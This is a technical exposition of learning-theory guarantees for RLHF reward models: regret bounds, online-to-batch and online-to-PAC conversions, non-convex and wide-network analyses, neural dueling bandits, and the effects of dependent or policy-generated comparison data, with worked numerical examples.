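| Deviation of the learner's losses | 10 × √(2 ln 40 / 100,000) | 0.086 |
| Deviation of the comparator's losses | 10 × √(ln 40 / 200,000) | 0.043 |
| Total | | 0.160 |

The excess risk is at most about 0.16 nats, while guessing has a risk of 0.69. Orabona's version of the theorem uses the larger deviation term twice and would give a bound of 0.20. A sharper form of the martingale inequality would use the smaller term twice and give 0.12.

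For comparison, the Rademacher bound is 0.11 nats for a frozen model whose reward differences never exceed 5. Halving the weight norm to 2.5 gives the same class of models, and the bound from regret becomes 0.08 nats. Here the online argument gives a slightly better guarantee than the classical one, and it applies to an algorithm that uses each comparison only once.

But excess risk is added to the loss that no model can avoid. In the earlier example of a 69% preference, that loss is 0.62 nats, which brings the bound on total loss to 0.78, worse than the 0.69 from guessing. Because the bound on excess risk falls as 1/√T, it would take about 470,000 comparisons to guarantee a total below 0.69.

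Developers can also leave out the comparator and use the loss they observed during training. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues state their main theorem in this form. The risk of the averaged head is at most the learner's average loss during the run plus C √[2 ln(1/δ) / T], which is 0.077 nats here. This guarantee requires no regret bound, and it is tighter if the learner did much better than its worst case.

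Three details of ordinary training practice weaken the result or take it out of reach:

- The theorem covers the average of the heads from the whole run, while developers usually keep the last one.
- It allows only one pass over the data. On a second pass, which several of Malik and colleagues' best reward models had, the learner has already trained on each comparison, so the comparison is no longer a fair test.
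- It assumes an update after every comparison. With one gradient step per batch of 64, the learner makes 64 times fewer updates, and the regret term grows by a factor of 8, to 0.25 nats. The total is then 0.38.

### Faster rates and the constant exponential in the reward range

Gradient descent's bound holds for all convex losses, including straight lines. The logistic loss is curved, and a learner can use the curvature to settle on good parameters faster. An algorithm called Online Newton Step does this, and its regret grows only as log T. Writing M for the largest possible reward difference (10 in the example) and d for the number of features, the bound is proportional to

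d e^M log T

according to Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient Improper Learning for Online Logistic Regression*. The exponential comes from confident mistakes. What matters for the algorithm is the loss's curvature divided by the square of its slope. For the logistic loss this ratio is e^z, where z is the reward difference in favour of the response that the person chose. When the model is undecided the ratio is 1. When it is wrong by a margin of 10, the ratio is e^(−10), or 0.000045, because the loss there is almost a straight line. The standard analysis assumes this worst value at every step.

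With M = 10, the constant e^M is about 22,000. Even for a head with a single feature, and ignoring other constants, the logarithmic bound drops below the bound for gradient descent only after roughly 2.3 billion comparisons.

Part of this penalty is unavoidable. Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014) proved in *Logistic Regression: Tight Bounds for Stochastic and Online Optimization* that the logistic loss gives no advantage over an uncurved loss, such as the hinge loss, until the number of steps is exponential in the size of the parameter set. Jézéquel and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound of order M^(2/3) T^(1/3) on worst-case regret when T is at most of order e^M, even with one feature. The 100,000 comparisons in the example already exceed e^10, which is about 22,000, but if reward differences could reach 20, the threshold would be about 485 million.

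The lower bound applies to proper learners, which must predict with a single model from the comparator class. For a reward model, that means one linear head, fixed before the next pair arrives. An improper learner may predict in other ways, although its regret is still measured against the best linear head. *Logistic Regression: The Importance of Being Improper* (Foster et al., 2018) uses this freedom to replace the exponential constant with a logarithm. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the allowed heads, gives more weight to those that have predicted well, and outputs the average of their predicted probabilities. An average of logistic functions is generally not a logistic function of any linear score, so the lower bound does not apply.

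That average is hard to compute. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) puts the total computation for the 2018 method at M^18 T^37. For T = 100,000 comparisons, T^37 alone is 10^185. Two later methods need less computation.

Jézéquel and colleagues' method, AIOLI, has somewhat higher regret but runs faster. It replaces each past loss with a quadratic approximation whose curvature depends on how wrong the prediction was. Before predicting on a new pair, it adds the losses for both possible labels to its objective and solves for the weights again. If the learner is about to make a confident mistake, the true label has the larger loss, which pulls the prediction back towards even odds.

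Di Gennaro and colleagues return to averaging over heads, but start from a Gaussian distribution over all weights instead of a uniform one over a ball. This makes sampling much easier and keeps the better regret bound. They also show that when some head ranks every comparison correctly by a clear margin, the regret eventually stops depending on the norm limit. Noisy human labels make this unlikely in a large dataset.

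The next table applies these bounds to the linear head with M = 10, T = 100,000 and d = 4,096, the number of features in Llama 3.1 8B. The regret figures for Online Newton Step and the two averaging methods omit unspecified constants, as do all the figures for computation.

| Learner | Regret grows as | Nats per comparison | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | M√T | 0.032 | Td |
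| Online Newton Step | d e^M log T | about 10,000 | Td³ |
| Averaging, uniform prior (2018) | d log(MT) | 0.57 | M^18 T^37 |
| AIOLI (2020) | dM log(MT) | 1.5 | Td² + T log T |
| Averaging, Gaussian prior (2026) | d log(MT) | 0.57 | M³T⁵ |

Gradient descent has much the best guarantee here, because only its bound does not grow with d. By the exact form of its theorem, AIOLI's bound is better than 0.032 only for heads with 35 features or fewer. With 4,096 features, it needs about 4 billion comparisons to match gradient descent's. The logarithmic rates improve the guarantee for small problems, but not for a reward model at this scale.

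Improper learners have another drawback for RLHF: they may not supply a reward. For example, three heads might each rank responses A, B and C with high confidence, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A and the last as C, A, B. Averaging their probabilities favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each by about two to one, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. AIOLI computes new weights for every pair, so a response's score depends on what it is compared with, whereas a policy trains on scores for individual responses. Averaging the heads' scores instead of their probabilities would restore a reward function, but the result would be a single linear head, which the lower bound covers.

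Faster regret also needs a faster conversion. In the linear-head example the two deviation terms contribute 0.13 of the 0.16 nats, and they would stay the same if the regret were zero. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) showed that for suitably curved losses the whole excess risk can shrink as log T / T. Foster and colleagues claimed a result of this type for their improper learner, but *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) reports that the conversion was incorrect and supplies a replacement. With a modified learner, the excess risk is of order

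(R_T + γ ln(1/δ)) / T, where γ = 4 max(1/α, m)

Here m is the largest difference between two losses and α measures curvature. For a learner that predicts probabilities directly, α is 1, so γ is 40 and the deviation term is about 0.001 nats. For a linear head, α is e^(−10) and the deviation term is about 2.6 nats. *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (2024) gives an excess-risk bound for logistic regression that does not depend on the norm of the best predictor.

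### Online-to-PAC conversion

Online-to-batch conversion covers only models that an online learner with low regret has produced. Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, use regret in a different way, to bound the gap between risk and training loss for a model trained by any method. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees that hold with high probability.)

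They imagine a game played on the training data. At each step an online learner chooses a probability distribution over models, and then sees the next comparison. The cost of a model w at step t is the amount by which its loss on that comparison exceeds its risk:

c_t(w) = ℓ_t(w) − F(w)

The learner cannot win or lose this game on average. It chooses before seeing the comparison, so its expected cost is zero at every step, whatever its strategy. The comparator is the model W that developers actually trained, which has seen all the data. Its average cost is its training loss minus its risk, which is minus the gap. Subtracting one from the other gives an exact identity:

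gap = (regret against W) / T − (the learner's average cost)

Suppose W has a training loss of 0.50 nats and a risk of 0.60. Its average cost in the game is −0.10, while the learner's is close to zero, so the learner's regret is about 0.10 per step. If some online algorithm is guaranteed a regret of at most 0.03 per step against W, a gap of 0.10 between risk and training loss can occur only if the draw of the data is unlucky. The algorithm only has to exist. Nobody could run it in practice, because the costs depend on the unknown risk.

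This removes the need for a convex loss, because the learner chooses distributions over models, and an expectation is linear in the distribution even when the loss is a complicated function of the network's weights. The comparator can also depend on the sample, because regret bounds of this kind hold against a comparator chosen afterwards. The result therefore applies to a neural reward model trained in the usual way, with any number of passes over the data.

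The difficulty moves into the regret term. The standard algorithm for this game multiplies each model's weight by a factor that depends on its cost, and its regret depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained distribution from the starting one. The resulting guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound. In Orabona's version, for losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

√[20(KL + 1) / T] + √[2 ln(1/δ) / T]

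With 100,000 comparisons, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the divergence is at most about 42 nats. The standard PAC-Bayes bound has better constants and raises that limit to about 1,985 nats, but a network with a billion 16-bit parameters and a uniform prior has a divergence of 1.1 × 10^10 nats. Lugosi and Neu obtain other bounds by changing the imagined algorithm. One of these replaces the divergence with a squared distance between distributions, so it can cover training that outputs a single set of weights.

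They also explain why they bound the gap and not the excess risk. Low regret against every model in a class is possible only if the class is simple enough for training loss to be close to risk for all its members at once, which can't be expected of large networks without assumptions about the data. A bound on the gap is a weaker guarantee, but developers can still add it to the training loss to get an upper limit on risk.

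The argument still requires independent draws from one distribution. The learner's expected cost is zero only because each new comparison comes from the distribution that defines the risk, regardless of what came before. If a policy trained on earlier reward models generates the responses in the next comparison, the expected cost may not be zero, and the identity no longer bounds the gap.

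## Neural networks and the loss of convexity

Training only a linear head on a frozen language model gives a convex loss. Developers usually train the whole network, however, and then the log loss is still convex in the reward difference but not in the weights. The guarantee for online gradient descent needs convexity in the regret proof, to bound ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u) by the gradient term g_t·(w_t − u), and in the conversion to risk, to justify averaging the parameters from the whole run. There are good replacements for the averaging, but not for the gradient inequality.

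### Choosing a model without averaging

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units might have the output a₁ max(0, v₁x) + a₂ max(0, v₂x). With v = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1), the output is x. Swapping the units gives v = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), and the output is still x. But averaging the two settings makes every weight zero, so the network gives every response the same reward.

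The simplest replacement for averaging is to pick one of the learner's past models at random. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, state the theorem that the expected excess risk of the chosen model is at most the regret per step. The theorem doesn't require convexity, because the expected risk of a random pick is the average of F(w_t), which the martingale argument already bounds. A single pick can still be worse than average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that its excess risk is more than ten times the average is at most one in ten.

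Testing saved models on later data is safer. Suppose developers save 100 models during the run and test them all on 20,000 further comparisons from the same distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for testing 100 models, all the measured error rates are within about 1.4 percentage points of the true ones with 95% probability. The correction is small because it covers only the 100 saved models, not every possible setting of the weights.

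The earlier guarantee based on the learner's average loss during the run extends to a network of any size, as long as the comparisons are independent and the losses are bounded. Without convexity, it limits the average risk of the past models but not the risk of the averaged model. Developers learn the average loss only after the run, so they need a regret bound to know in advance that it will be close to the best model's.

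### Gradient descent at a bad local minimum

The regret bound can fail even for a reward model with a single weight. Suppose each response has one feature φ, and its reward is max(0, wφ), with w between −5 and 5. Every comparison includes a neutral response with φ = 0, whose reward is always 0. The other response has φ = 1 in 90% of comparisons and φ = −1 in 10%, and people always prefer it to the neutral one.

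The best weight is 5, which predicts 90% of the comparisons almost perfectly and gives even odds on the rest, for an average loss of 0.08 nats. But if gradient descent starts at w = −1, responses with φ = 1 have a reward of 0, and a small change in w leaves it at 0, so those comparisons have no gradient. The other 10% push w down to −5, where it stays, with an average loss of 0.62 nats.

After 100,000 comparisons the regret is about 55,000 nats, and it keeps growing in proportion to T. No gradient in this example exceeds 1/2, so with a convex loss and the same starting point the bound would have been about 950. The bound does not hold here because the loss violates the gradient inequality. For a comparison with φ = 1, moving from w = −5 to w = 5 reduces the loss by 0.69 nats, but the gradient at w = −5 is zero, so the inequality would rule out any reduction.

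Penalising large weights does not solve the problem. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar one-weight model, with squared loss, to argue that retraining on all past data with such a penalty can still have linear regret. The sign of w determines which examples the model can fit, and shrinking w towards zero does not make the choice of sign more stable.

### Searching the whole class

The exponential-weights algorithm avoids local minima by keeping every model in a finite class. After each comparison it multiplies each model's weight by exp(−ηℓ_t(w)), and it predicts with a model drawn at random in proportion to the weights. With N models and losses between 0 and C, its expected regret is at most

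C √(T ln N / 2)

The proof, like online-to-PAC conversion, does not require convexity, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities. In the one-weight example, the bound is about 410 nats if w can take 1,001 evenly spaced values.

For a large network, dividing this bound by T gives essentially the finite-class bound, which is vacuous. The algorithm is also impossible to run. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of learning a yes-or-no answer for each of k inputs. There are 2^k possible functions, so with 100 inputs the algorithm maintains about 10^30 weights. That problem has a shortcut, since a learner can treat each input separately. But *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (Hazan, Singh and Zhang, 2017) explains why an efficient algorithm for all non-convex losses is unlikely. If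 the same loss arrives at every step, a learner with low regret has to come close to the loss's global minimum, and finding that minimum is NP-hard in general.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that an optimiser can do this search. At every step, their algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, adds a random linear term to the total loss and then retrains on all past data.

Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) prove in *Online Non-Convex Learning* that some randomness is unavoidable when losses are non-convex. Suppose a deterministic learner picks a number between −1 and 1 at each step. An adversary who knows the algorithm can predict the choice and set the loss to be a triangular bump centred there, with a height of 0.5 and falling to zero at a distance of 0.5. The learner loses 0.5 at every step, while some fixed number would lose at most 0.25 on average. The adversary cannot do this with convex losses,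 because a convex function cannot be high at one point and lower on both sides.

With one weight, the perturbed leader works as follows. The learner draws σ from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η and picks the w that minimises the total past loss minus σw. If no loss changes faster than G per unit of w, raising σ by 2G outweighs the effect of any single comparison on the minimiser. When the mean is large, a shift of 2G barely changes the distribution of σ. One more comparison therefore moves the choice by at most 2ηGD in expectation, where D is the length of the interval. The expected regret is at most

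D/η + 2ηG²DT

and the best η makes this about 2.8 GD√T. In the one-weight example that is about 4,500 nats, far below the 55,000 for gradient descent, because the optimiser can jump from negative to positive weights.

For models with d parameters, Agarwal and colleagues prove that regret grows at most as T^(2/3), multiplied by a polynomial in d. Suggala and Netrapalli improve this to d^(3/2)√T, which has the same dependence on T as the bound for convex losses. But three features of the result make it hard to use for a reward model:

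- *The number of parameters.* With a billion parameters, a range and slope whose product is 1, and constants ignored, it takes about 10^29 comparisons to bring the bound down to 0.1 nats per comparison.
- *The precision of the optimiser.* For a fixed number of parameters, the optimiser's error on the total past loss must be of order 1/√T. With 100,000 comparisons, that is about 0.003 nats over the entire dataset. Suggala and Netrapalli point out that stochastic gradient descent seems to find approximate global optima for deep networks, but this is much weaker than the precision they need.
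- *The number of retrainings.* The learner retrains after every comparison. If developers retrain in rounds, each round counts as one step, and the bound per comparison shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. With 19 rounds, as in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the bound for the one-weight example is 3.2 nats per comparison, which is worse than guessing.

### Settling for a stationary point

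Hazan and colleagues replace regret with a goal that gradient methods can reach. Let F_t be the average of the last h losses. Their "local regret" is the squared norm of F_t's gradient at the learner's current model, summed over all steps. If the model is at the edge of the allowed set, they ignore any part of the gradient that would push it outside.

After each comparison, their algorithm runs gradient descent on the average of the last h losses until the gradient norm is at most δ/h. The next comparison replaces one loss out of h, so it can change the gradient by at most 2G/h. The local regret is therefore at most

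(δ + 2G)² T / h²

and no algorithm can do better than order T/h² in the worst case. The losses have to be bounded and smooth, and the total number of gradient steps is of order Th. With δ = G = 1 and h = 1,000, the average squared gradient norm is at most 0.000009.

A small gradient shows that training has settled, but not that the model ranks responses well. In the one-weight example, a learner stuck at w = −5 has zero local regret because the only remaining gradient pushes w against its limit, but its ordinary regret still grows by 0.55 nats per comparison.

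### Networks wide enough to be almost linear

Another approach makes the network so wide that training hardly changes any individual weight. Let θ stand for all the weights and θ₀ for their random starting values. For small changes, the reward is approximately

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights at θ₀. This is a linear model with g(x) as its features, so its log loss is convex in θ. Theorists call the inner products g(x)·g(x′) the neural tangent kernel. In a wider network each weight has to move less to fit the data, and the approximation is better.

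Chen and colleagues use this to repair the regret proof. They call a loss ε-nearly convex if it never falls more than ε below any of its tangents. Each step of the proof then costs at most ε extra, so the regret bound increases by εT. For a two-layer network with m hidden units, weights within distance R of their starting values, and slopes of at most 1, the regret is at most

3R√T + 2R²T/√m

With R = 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.047 + 50/√m nats per comparison, so reducing the second term to 0.05 takes a million hidden units. The theorem assumes nothing about where the data come from and does not require realisability. It bounds a loss on single inputs, but the same argument works for a difference between two rewards, with a larger ε.

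Deep networks need far more width. Chen and colleagues require the width m to grow as k^36 so that the class can fit arbitrary labels on any k well-separated inputs. For k = 10, this factor alone is 10^36.

*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) improves the √T term to log T by adding a small random perturbation to the network's output. But the paper's general bound also adds twice the total loss of the best network, a term that vanishes only if some network fits every label. When people prefer A to B 69% of the time, even the ideal model has an average loss of 0.62 nats per comparison, and twice that is more than the loss from giving each option a 50% chance.

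### Neural dueling bandits

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, apply wide-network theory directly to preference comparisons. A bandit algorithm gets feedback only on the options it tries, and in a dueling bandit the feedback is a comparison between two of them. In each round the learner receives a prompt with K candidate responses, and then:

1. It retrains the network on all past comparisons, minimising the log loss plus a penalty λ on the squared distance of the weights from their starting values.
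2. It picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward.
3. It picks a second candidate by adding a bonus to each predicted reward. The bonus is larger when past comparisons give little information about the difference between that candidate and the one already picked.
4. It observes which of the two the person prefers.

Verma and colleagues' main theorem shows that, with high probability, the error in the predicted reward difference between any two candidates is at most a multiple of the uncertainty used in the bonus, plus a small term that shrinks as the network gets wider. They present this as a guarantee for reward models in RLHF. Unlike a bound on risk, it applies to each pair separately, including unfamiliar pairs, although it is looser for those.

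They then bound policy regret, the true reward lost by choosing these pairs instead of the best response each time. The bound depends on the effective dimension:

d̃ = ln det(I + (κ/λ) H)

The matrix H is the sum, over all rounds and all pairs of candidates, of the outer product of g(x) − g(x′) with itself, divided by the width. The constant κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so κ can be as low as 0.105. The quantity d̃ is roughly the number of directions in which candidates differ substantially. If each prompt has one pair, and the differences have length 1 and are spread evenly over q directions, then d̃ = q ln(1 + κT/(λq)).

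*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) uses an effective dimension in the same way for bandits that observe numerical rewards. A bound based on the number of parameters would be vacuous because a network has many more parameters than there are rounds.

The main term in Verma and colleagues' regret bound is of order d̃√T/κ. If d̃ grows as T^(1/4), the bound grows as T^(3/4), and the reward lost per round shrinks towards zero. If d̃ grows as fast as √T, the bound is linear in T and no longer guarantees that this loss shrinks. How fast d̃ grows depends on the data. Deb and colleagues prove that an adversary can choose the inputs and the reward function so that the corresponding bound for numerical rewards is linear in T.

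Even a small effective dimension d̃ can make the bound too large to be useful. A learner can lose at most 2 in reward per round. With T = 100,000, κ = 0.105, λ = 1 and 95% confidence, and ignoring the term that measures how complicated the true reward is, the bound is below 2 only if d̃ is less than about 28. By the formula above, d̃ is 24 if the differences are spread over three directions and 31 if they are spread over four. If every pair differed in a new direction, d̃ would be about 10,000, compared with 316 for √T.

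The theorem also requires an extremely wide network. In *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Oh, Park and Paik (2025) reduce the required width considerably. They measure uncertainty with only the last layer's features and assume the true reward is linear in a small set of unknown features. The table shows the required number of units per layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

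| Result | Feedback | Width grows as | T = 100 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* | Numerical rewards | T^7 | 10^14 | 10^35 |
| Verma and colleagues | Comparisons | T^14 | 10^28 | 10^70 |
| Oh and colleagues | Comparisons | T^6 | 10^12 | 10^30 |

Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, which is 4^6. If the two conditions are taken literally, the model would be wide enough for four comparisons under the one from Oh and colleagues, and for fewer than two under the earlier one.

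Verma and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated preferences with a known reward function. Each round had five candidates, each with a vector x of five random features, and the reward was either 10(x·θ)² or cos(3x·θ) for a random vector θ. Over 20 repetitions, the neural methods had lower regret than three methods that assume a linear reward, which is unsurprising because no linear function can represent either reward.

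The experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions, so they do not test it. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the learner retrained only every 20 rounds, with 50 gradient steps each time. The squared reward averaged about 5.6, while the theorem assumes a maximum of 1. Verma and colleagues also recomputed the gradient features from the current weights, whereas the theory keeps them fixed at their starting values. The results suggest that the algorithm works well outside the conditions its guarantee requires, but they do not show why.

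### Networks that learn new features

Wide-network theory relies on g(x) staying fixed, so it cannot describe a network that learns useful features during training. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the network has to do this. The input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates, and the true reward depends only on u = θ*·x, the input's component along one hidden direction θ*. A two-layer network has to find θ* and then learn how the reward varies with u.

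At first, each hidden unit points in a random direction. With d = 1,000, its overlap with θ* is typically about 0.03, and gradient descent has to amplify this overlap. How quickly it does so depends on the shape of the reward. For example, the reward −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) is uncorrelated with every polynomial in u of degree one, two or three, so the early gradients are tiny. Online gradient descent on the raw rewards then needs on the order of d³ samples, or about a billion for d = 1,000, before the overlap grows substantially.

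Higuchi and colleagues weight each sample by exp(y/β), where y is the observed reward. This is the same exponential that turns a reward into a policy under a KL penalty. The weighted reward y exp(y/β) expands to y + y²/β + …, and the squared term correlates with a polynomial of degree two. The number of samples needed to begin aligning with θ* falls to order β²d, up to logarithmic factors. In this phase, β must stay above a fixed threshold, or a few misleading samples with high rewards can dominate.

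A model with fixed features cannot favour the direction θ*, because its features are set before any rewards are observed. There are about 4 × 10^10 independent polynomials of degree four in 1,000 variables, and without a preferred direction the model has to be fitted over all of them.

Once enough hidden units point along θ*, Higuchi and colleagues freeze them and fit the output weights. They then bound the true reward lost by the policy that the fitted reward model produces. If the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, the bound's finite-sample term scales as β^(−1.375) n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples. Ignoring a coverage factor that also depends on β, halving β requires about 45 times as much data to keep this term constant.

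That calculation weights samples by their observed rewards. If the weights come from an imperfect earlier reward model instead, the amount of data required depends on the number of directions the network uses. With ten directions, halving β requires about 16,000 times as much data under the general bound. Higuchi and colleagues see this as a statistical cause of over-optimisation, because errors in the earlier reward model concentrate training on the wrong regions.

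The analysis assumes independent Gaussian inputs and noisy numerical rewards, not comparisons. It covers a single sequence of training and policy optimisation, and does not bound regret on data whose distribution changes.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

A reward model fine-tuned from a pretrained language model meets neither theory's assumptions. Its weights start from pretraining rather than a random draw, its layers are far too narrow for the wide-network theorems, and its inputs are text. But either theory could be a good approximation. If the pretrained network already represents what people care about, small changes to its weights may be enough, and a linear approximation around the pretrained weights could be accurate at ordinary widths. If people's preferences depend on something the network represents poorly, its features have to change, as in the analysis by Higuchi and colleagues.

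Zhu and colleagues successfully compressed updates, which is indirect evidence that useful changes to a pretrained network can be small. However, they trained policies, not reward models, and an update with a short description can still change a network's features substantially.

Developers could test the linear approximation by training a linear reward model on the gradient features g(x), computed at the pretrained weights, and checking its accuracy on new comparisons against that of a fully fine-tuned network. If the two are similar, developers can use the linear model, for which the convex guarantee holds exactly at any network width. If they rescale the gradient features to have norm at most 1, limit the weight change to norm 5, and define the reward as g(x)·(θ − θ₀), the earlier bound of 0.16 nats for 100,000 independent comparisons applies unchanged, even with billions of parameters.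 The bound is on excess risk relative to the best linear model of this kind, so it would be much less useful if there were a large gap in accuracy between the linear model and the fine-tuned network.

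## Data that depend on time and on the learner's own past

Every risk bound so far has required independent comparisons from one distribution. RLHF breaks this assumption because prompts arrive in bursts on the same topic, labellers rank several responses to one prompt, the policy that writes the responses has trained on earlier comparisons, and people's preferences change. Regret bounds still hold, because they apply to any sequence of data, but it is difficult to derive risk bounds from them.

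### Dependence that fades with time

Suppose every prompt is about either cooking or tax. With probability 0.9 the next prompt keeps the topic of the last one, and otherwise the source picks a topic at random. Neighbouring prompts are strongly dependent, but knowing one prompt's topic is almost no help in guessing the topic fifty prompts later. This process is mixing, which means that the distribution of the data k steps ahead, given everything that has happened so far, approaches one fixed distribution as k grows. The mixing coefficient φ(k) is twice the largest total variation distance, over all possible pasts, between the conditional distribution and the fixed one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. Here φ(k) = 0.9^k, which is below 0.01 for k ≥ 44.

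*The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2012) uses nearly the same process to show that low regret does not guarantee low risk on such data. Each topic is coded as +1 or −1, and the learner picks a number w between −1 and 1. Its loss is w times the next topic. A learner that always picks the opposite of the last topic has an average loss of −0.9. Yet every w has a risk of exactly zero, because both topics are equally common in the long run. With independent data, the average risk of the learner's models would have to be close to its average loss.

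Agarwal and Duchi rule this out by requiring the learner to change slowly. Comparison t + τ is almost a fresh draw as far as the model w_t is concerned, and a slow learner's model at step t + τ has nearly the same loss on it as w_t does. For convex losses, the excess risk of the averaged parameters is then at most the regret per step plus

(τ − 1)Gκ + 2GD √[2τ ln(τ/δ) / T] + GDφ(τ) + 2(τ − 1)GD/T

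where κ is the average limit on how far the parameters move in one step and D is the diameter of the parameter set. For the earlier linear head with 100,000 comparisons, gradient descent moves at most 0.016 per step. With τ = 44, the first term alone is 1.36 nats, about twice the loss from guessing.

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, drop the requirement of slow change. They modify the imaginary game of Lugosi and Neu so that the learner sees each comparison only d steps late. By then the dependence has mostly faded, and the learner's expected cost is again close to zero. One way to play the delayed game is to run d copies of an ordinary learner in rotation, each handling every d-th comparison. If the ordinary learner has regret R(T), the rotation has regret of at most d R(T/d). For losses between 0 and 1,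 the gap between risk and training loss is at most

d R(T/d) / T + φ_d + √[2d ln(1/δ) / T]

Here φ_d limits how far the expected loss d steps ahead can fall below the risk. When R grows as √T, the bound is the same as for T/d independent comparisons, plus φ_d. With d = 44 in the topic example, 100,000 comparisons count as about 2,300 independent ones. The result applies to reward models trained by any method, including neural networks.

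Abélès and colleagues point out that, with delays, the earlier result would also no longer need its stability condition. The linear head's bound of 0.16 nats would then grow by a factor of √44, to about 1.06, and bringing it back to 0.16 would take about 4.4 million comparisons. If dependence fades slowly, with φ_d shrinking only as 1/d, the bound falls as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four.

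These calculations assume that φ is known. In *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024) prove a similar bound without delays. They note that there is no practical way to find the decay rate of an unknown process, or even to tell whether it mixes, without knowing something else about its structure.

Mixing is a reasonable assumption for prompts but a poor one for the policy. If early comparisons lead the reward model to favour long answers and the policy starts producing them, comparisons 10,000 steps later still reflect the early ones, and the data have no fixed distribution to return to.

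### Comparisons that share a prompt

A labeller who ranks K responses to one prompt produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so one prompt could yield up to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in K − 1 separate updates. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as a single element of a training batch. This improved accuracy and log loss on validation data and reduced computation, since the network processed each response only once.

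The theory supports the same remedy, which is to count each whole ranking as one data point. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the label for A and C follows. A learner that has trained on the first two pairs has in effect seen the third label, so the third comparison is no longer a fair test. If each ranking is one data point and its loss is the average over its pairs, the standard bounds apply as long as the prompts are independent.

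The drawback is that the sample size becomes the number of prompts. With nine responses per prompt, 100,000 pairs come from about 2,800 prompts, and the linear head's bound rises from 0.16 to 0.96 nats. The larger bound allows for the worst case, in which the 36 pairs from a prompt are no more informative than one. They are usually more informative than that, but much less so than 36 independent comparisons, because nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings and the 36 labels together therefore carry at most 18.5 bits.

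### Comparisons written by the learner's own policy

The martingale argument survives even when the policy has trained on the reward model's scores. Let F_t(w) be the risk of model w on the distribution that produces comparison t. That distribution may depend on everything that came before, including w_t itself. The only requirement is that w_t is fixed before the comparison arrives. Each comparison is then still a fair test of w_t, now on its own distribution, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

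average of F_t(w_t) ≤ average of ℓ_t(w_t) + C √[2 ln(1/δ) / T]

The policy may respond to the reward model in any way, and the loss need not be convex. For the linear head, the last term is still 0.077 nats.

The left side is now the average risk of each model on the comparisons of its own time. With independent data all the F_t were the same function, so a low average was evidence of low risk on future data. Now F_{T+1} may be unlike any of the earlier F_t, and the inequality does not limit the last model's risk on it. Averaging the parameters does not help either, because the averaged model would lead to a new policy whose responses nobody has compared.

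Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that low regret also bounds the loss of a deployed model. Suppose developers pick one of the T models at random and deploy it, and it produces the same data as before. Its expected loss is at most R_T/T above that of the best fixed alternative on the same data, which is 0.032 nats for the linear head. They extend the theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which is the relevant case for a policy that keeps training from its previous state.

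The high-probability version of the bound is much weaker for large models, because the best alternative depends on which data the learner happened to produce, and the bound therefore has to cover every alternative at once. For a head with 4,096 features, this adds about 14 nats.

The alternative model is also judged only on data that the learner's models produced. If developers had deployed it instead, the policy would have generated different responses, and the alternative model's loss on those could be much higher.

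### A policy that moves towards errors

An invented example shows how much the average can hide. Suppose responses fall into clusters, and the reward model overrates K of them and scores the rest correctly. Each round, the policy moves to an overrated cluster if any remain. People's comparisons of its responses reveal the error, and retraining corrects that cluster's score without changing any other.

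Each overrated cluster causes an error in exactly one round. With K = 20 and 1,000 rounds, the learner errs in 2% of rounds. With K above 1,000, it errs in every round, even though it corrects every error it meets. The martingale inequality holds in both cases, since it only bounds the gap between the average risk and the average loss that developers have already observed.

Testing the reward model on the initial policy's responses would not distinguish the cases. If 2,000 overrated clusters together make up 0.2% of those responses, the reward model judges the other 99.8% correctly and still fails in every round.

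The timing of the errors also matters. The 20 bad rounds come first only if the policy can reach every cluster from the start. If it can write some kinds of response only late in training, an error may fall in the last round. In that case the average is still 2%, but the finished policy writes only overrated responses.

If the reward model scores a cluster of responses too low, the policy avoids that cluster and the scores stay wrong. The reward model can then correctly predict every comparison it receives and still steer the policy away from the best responses.

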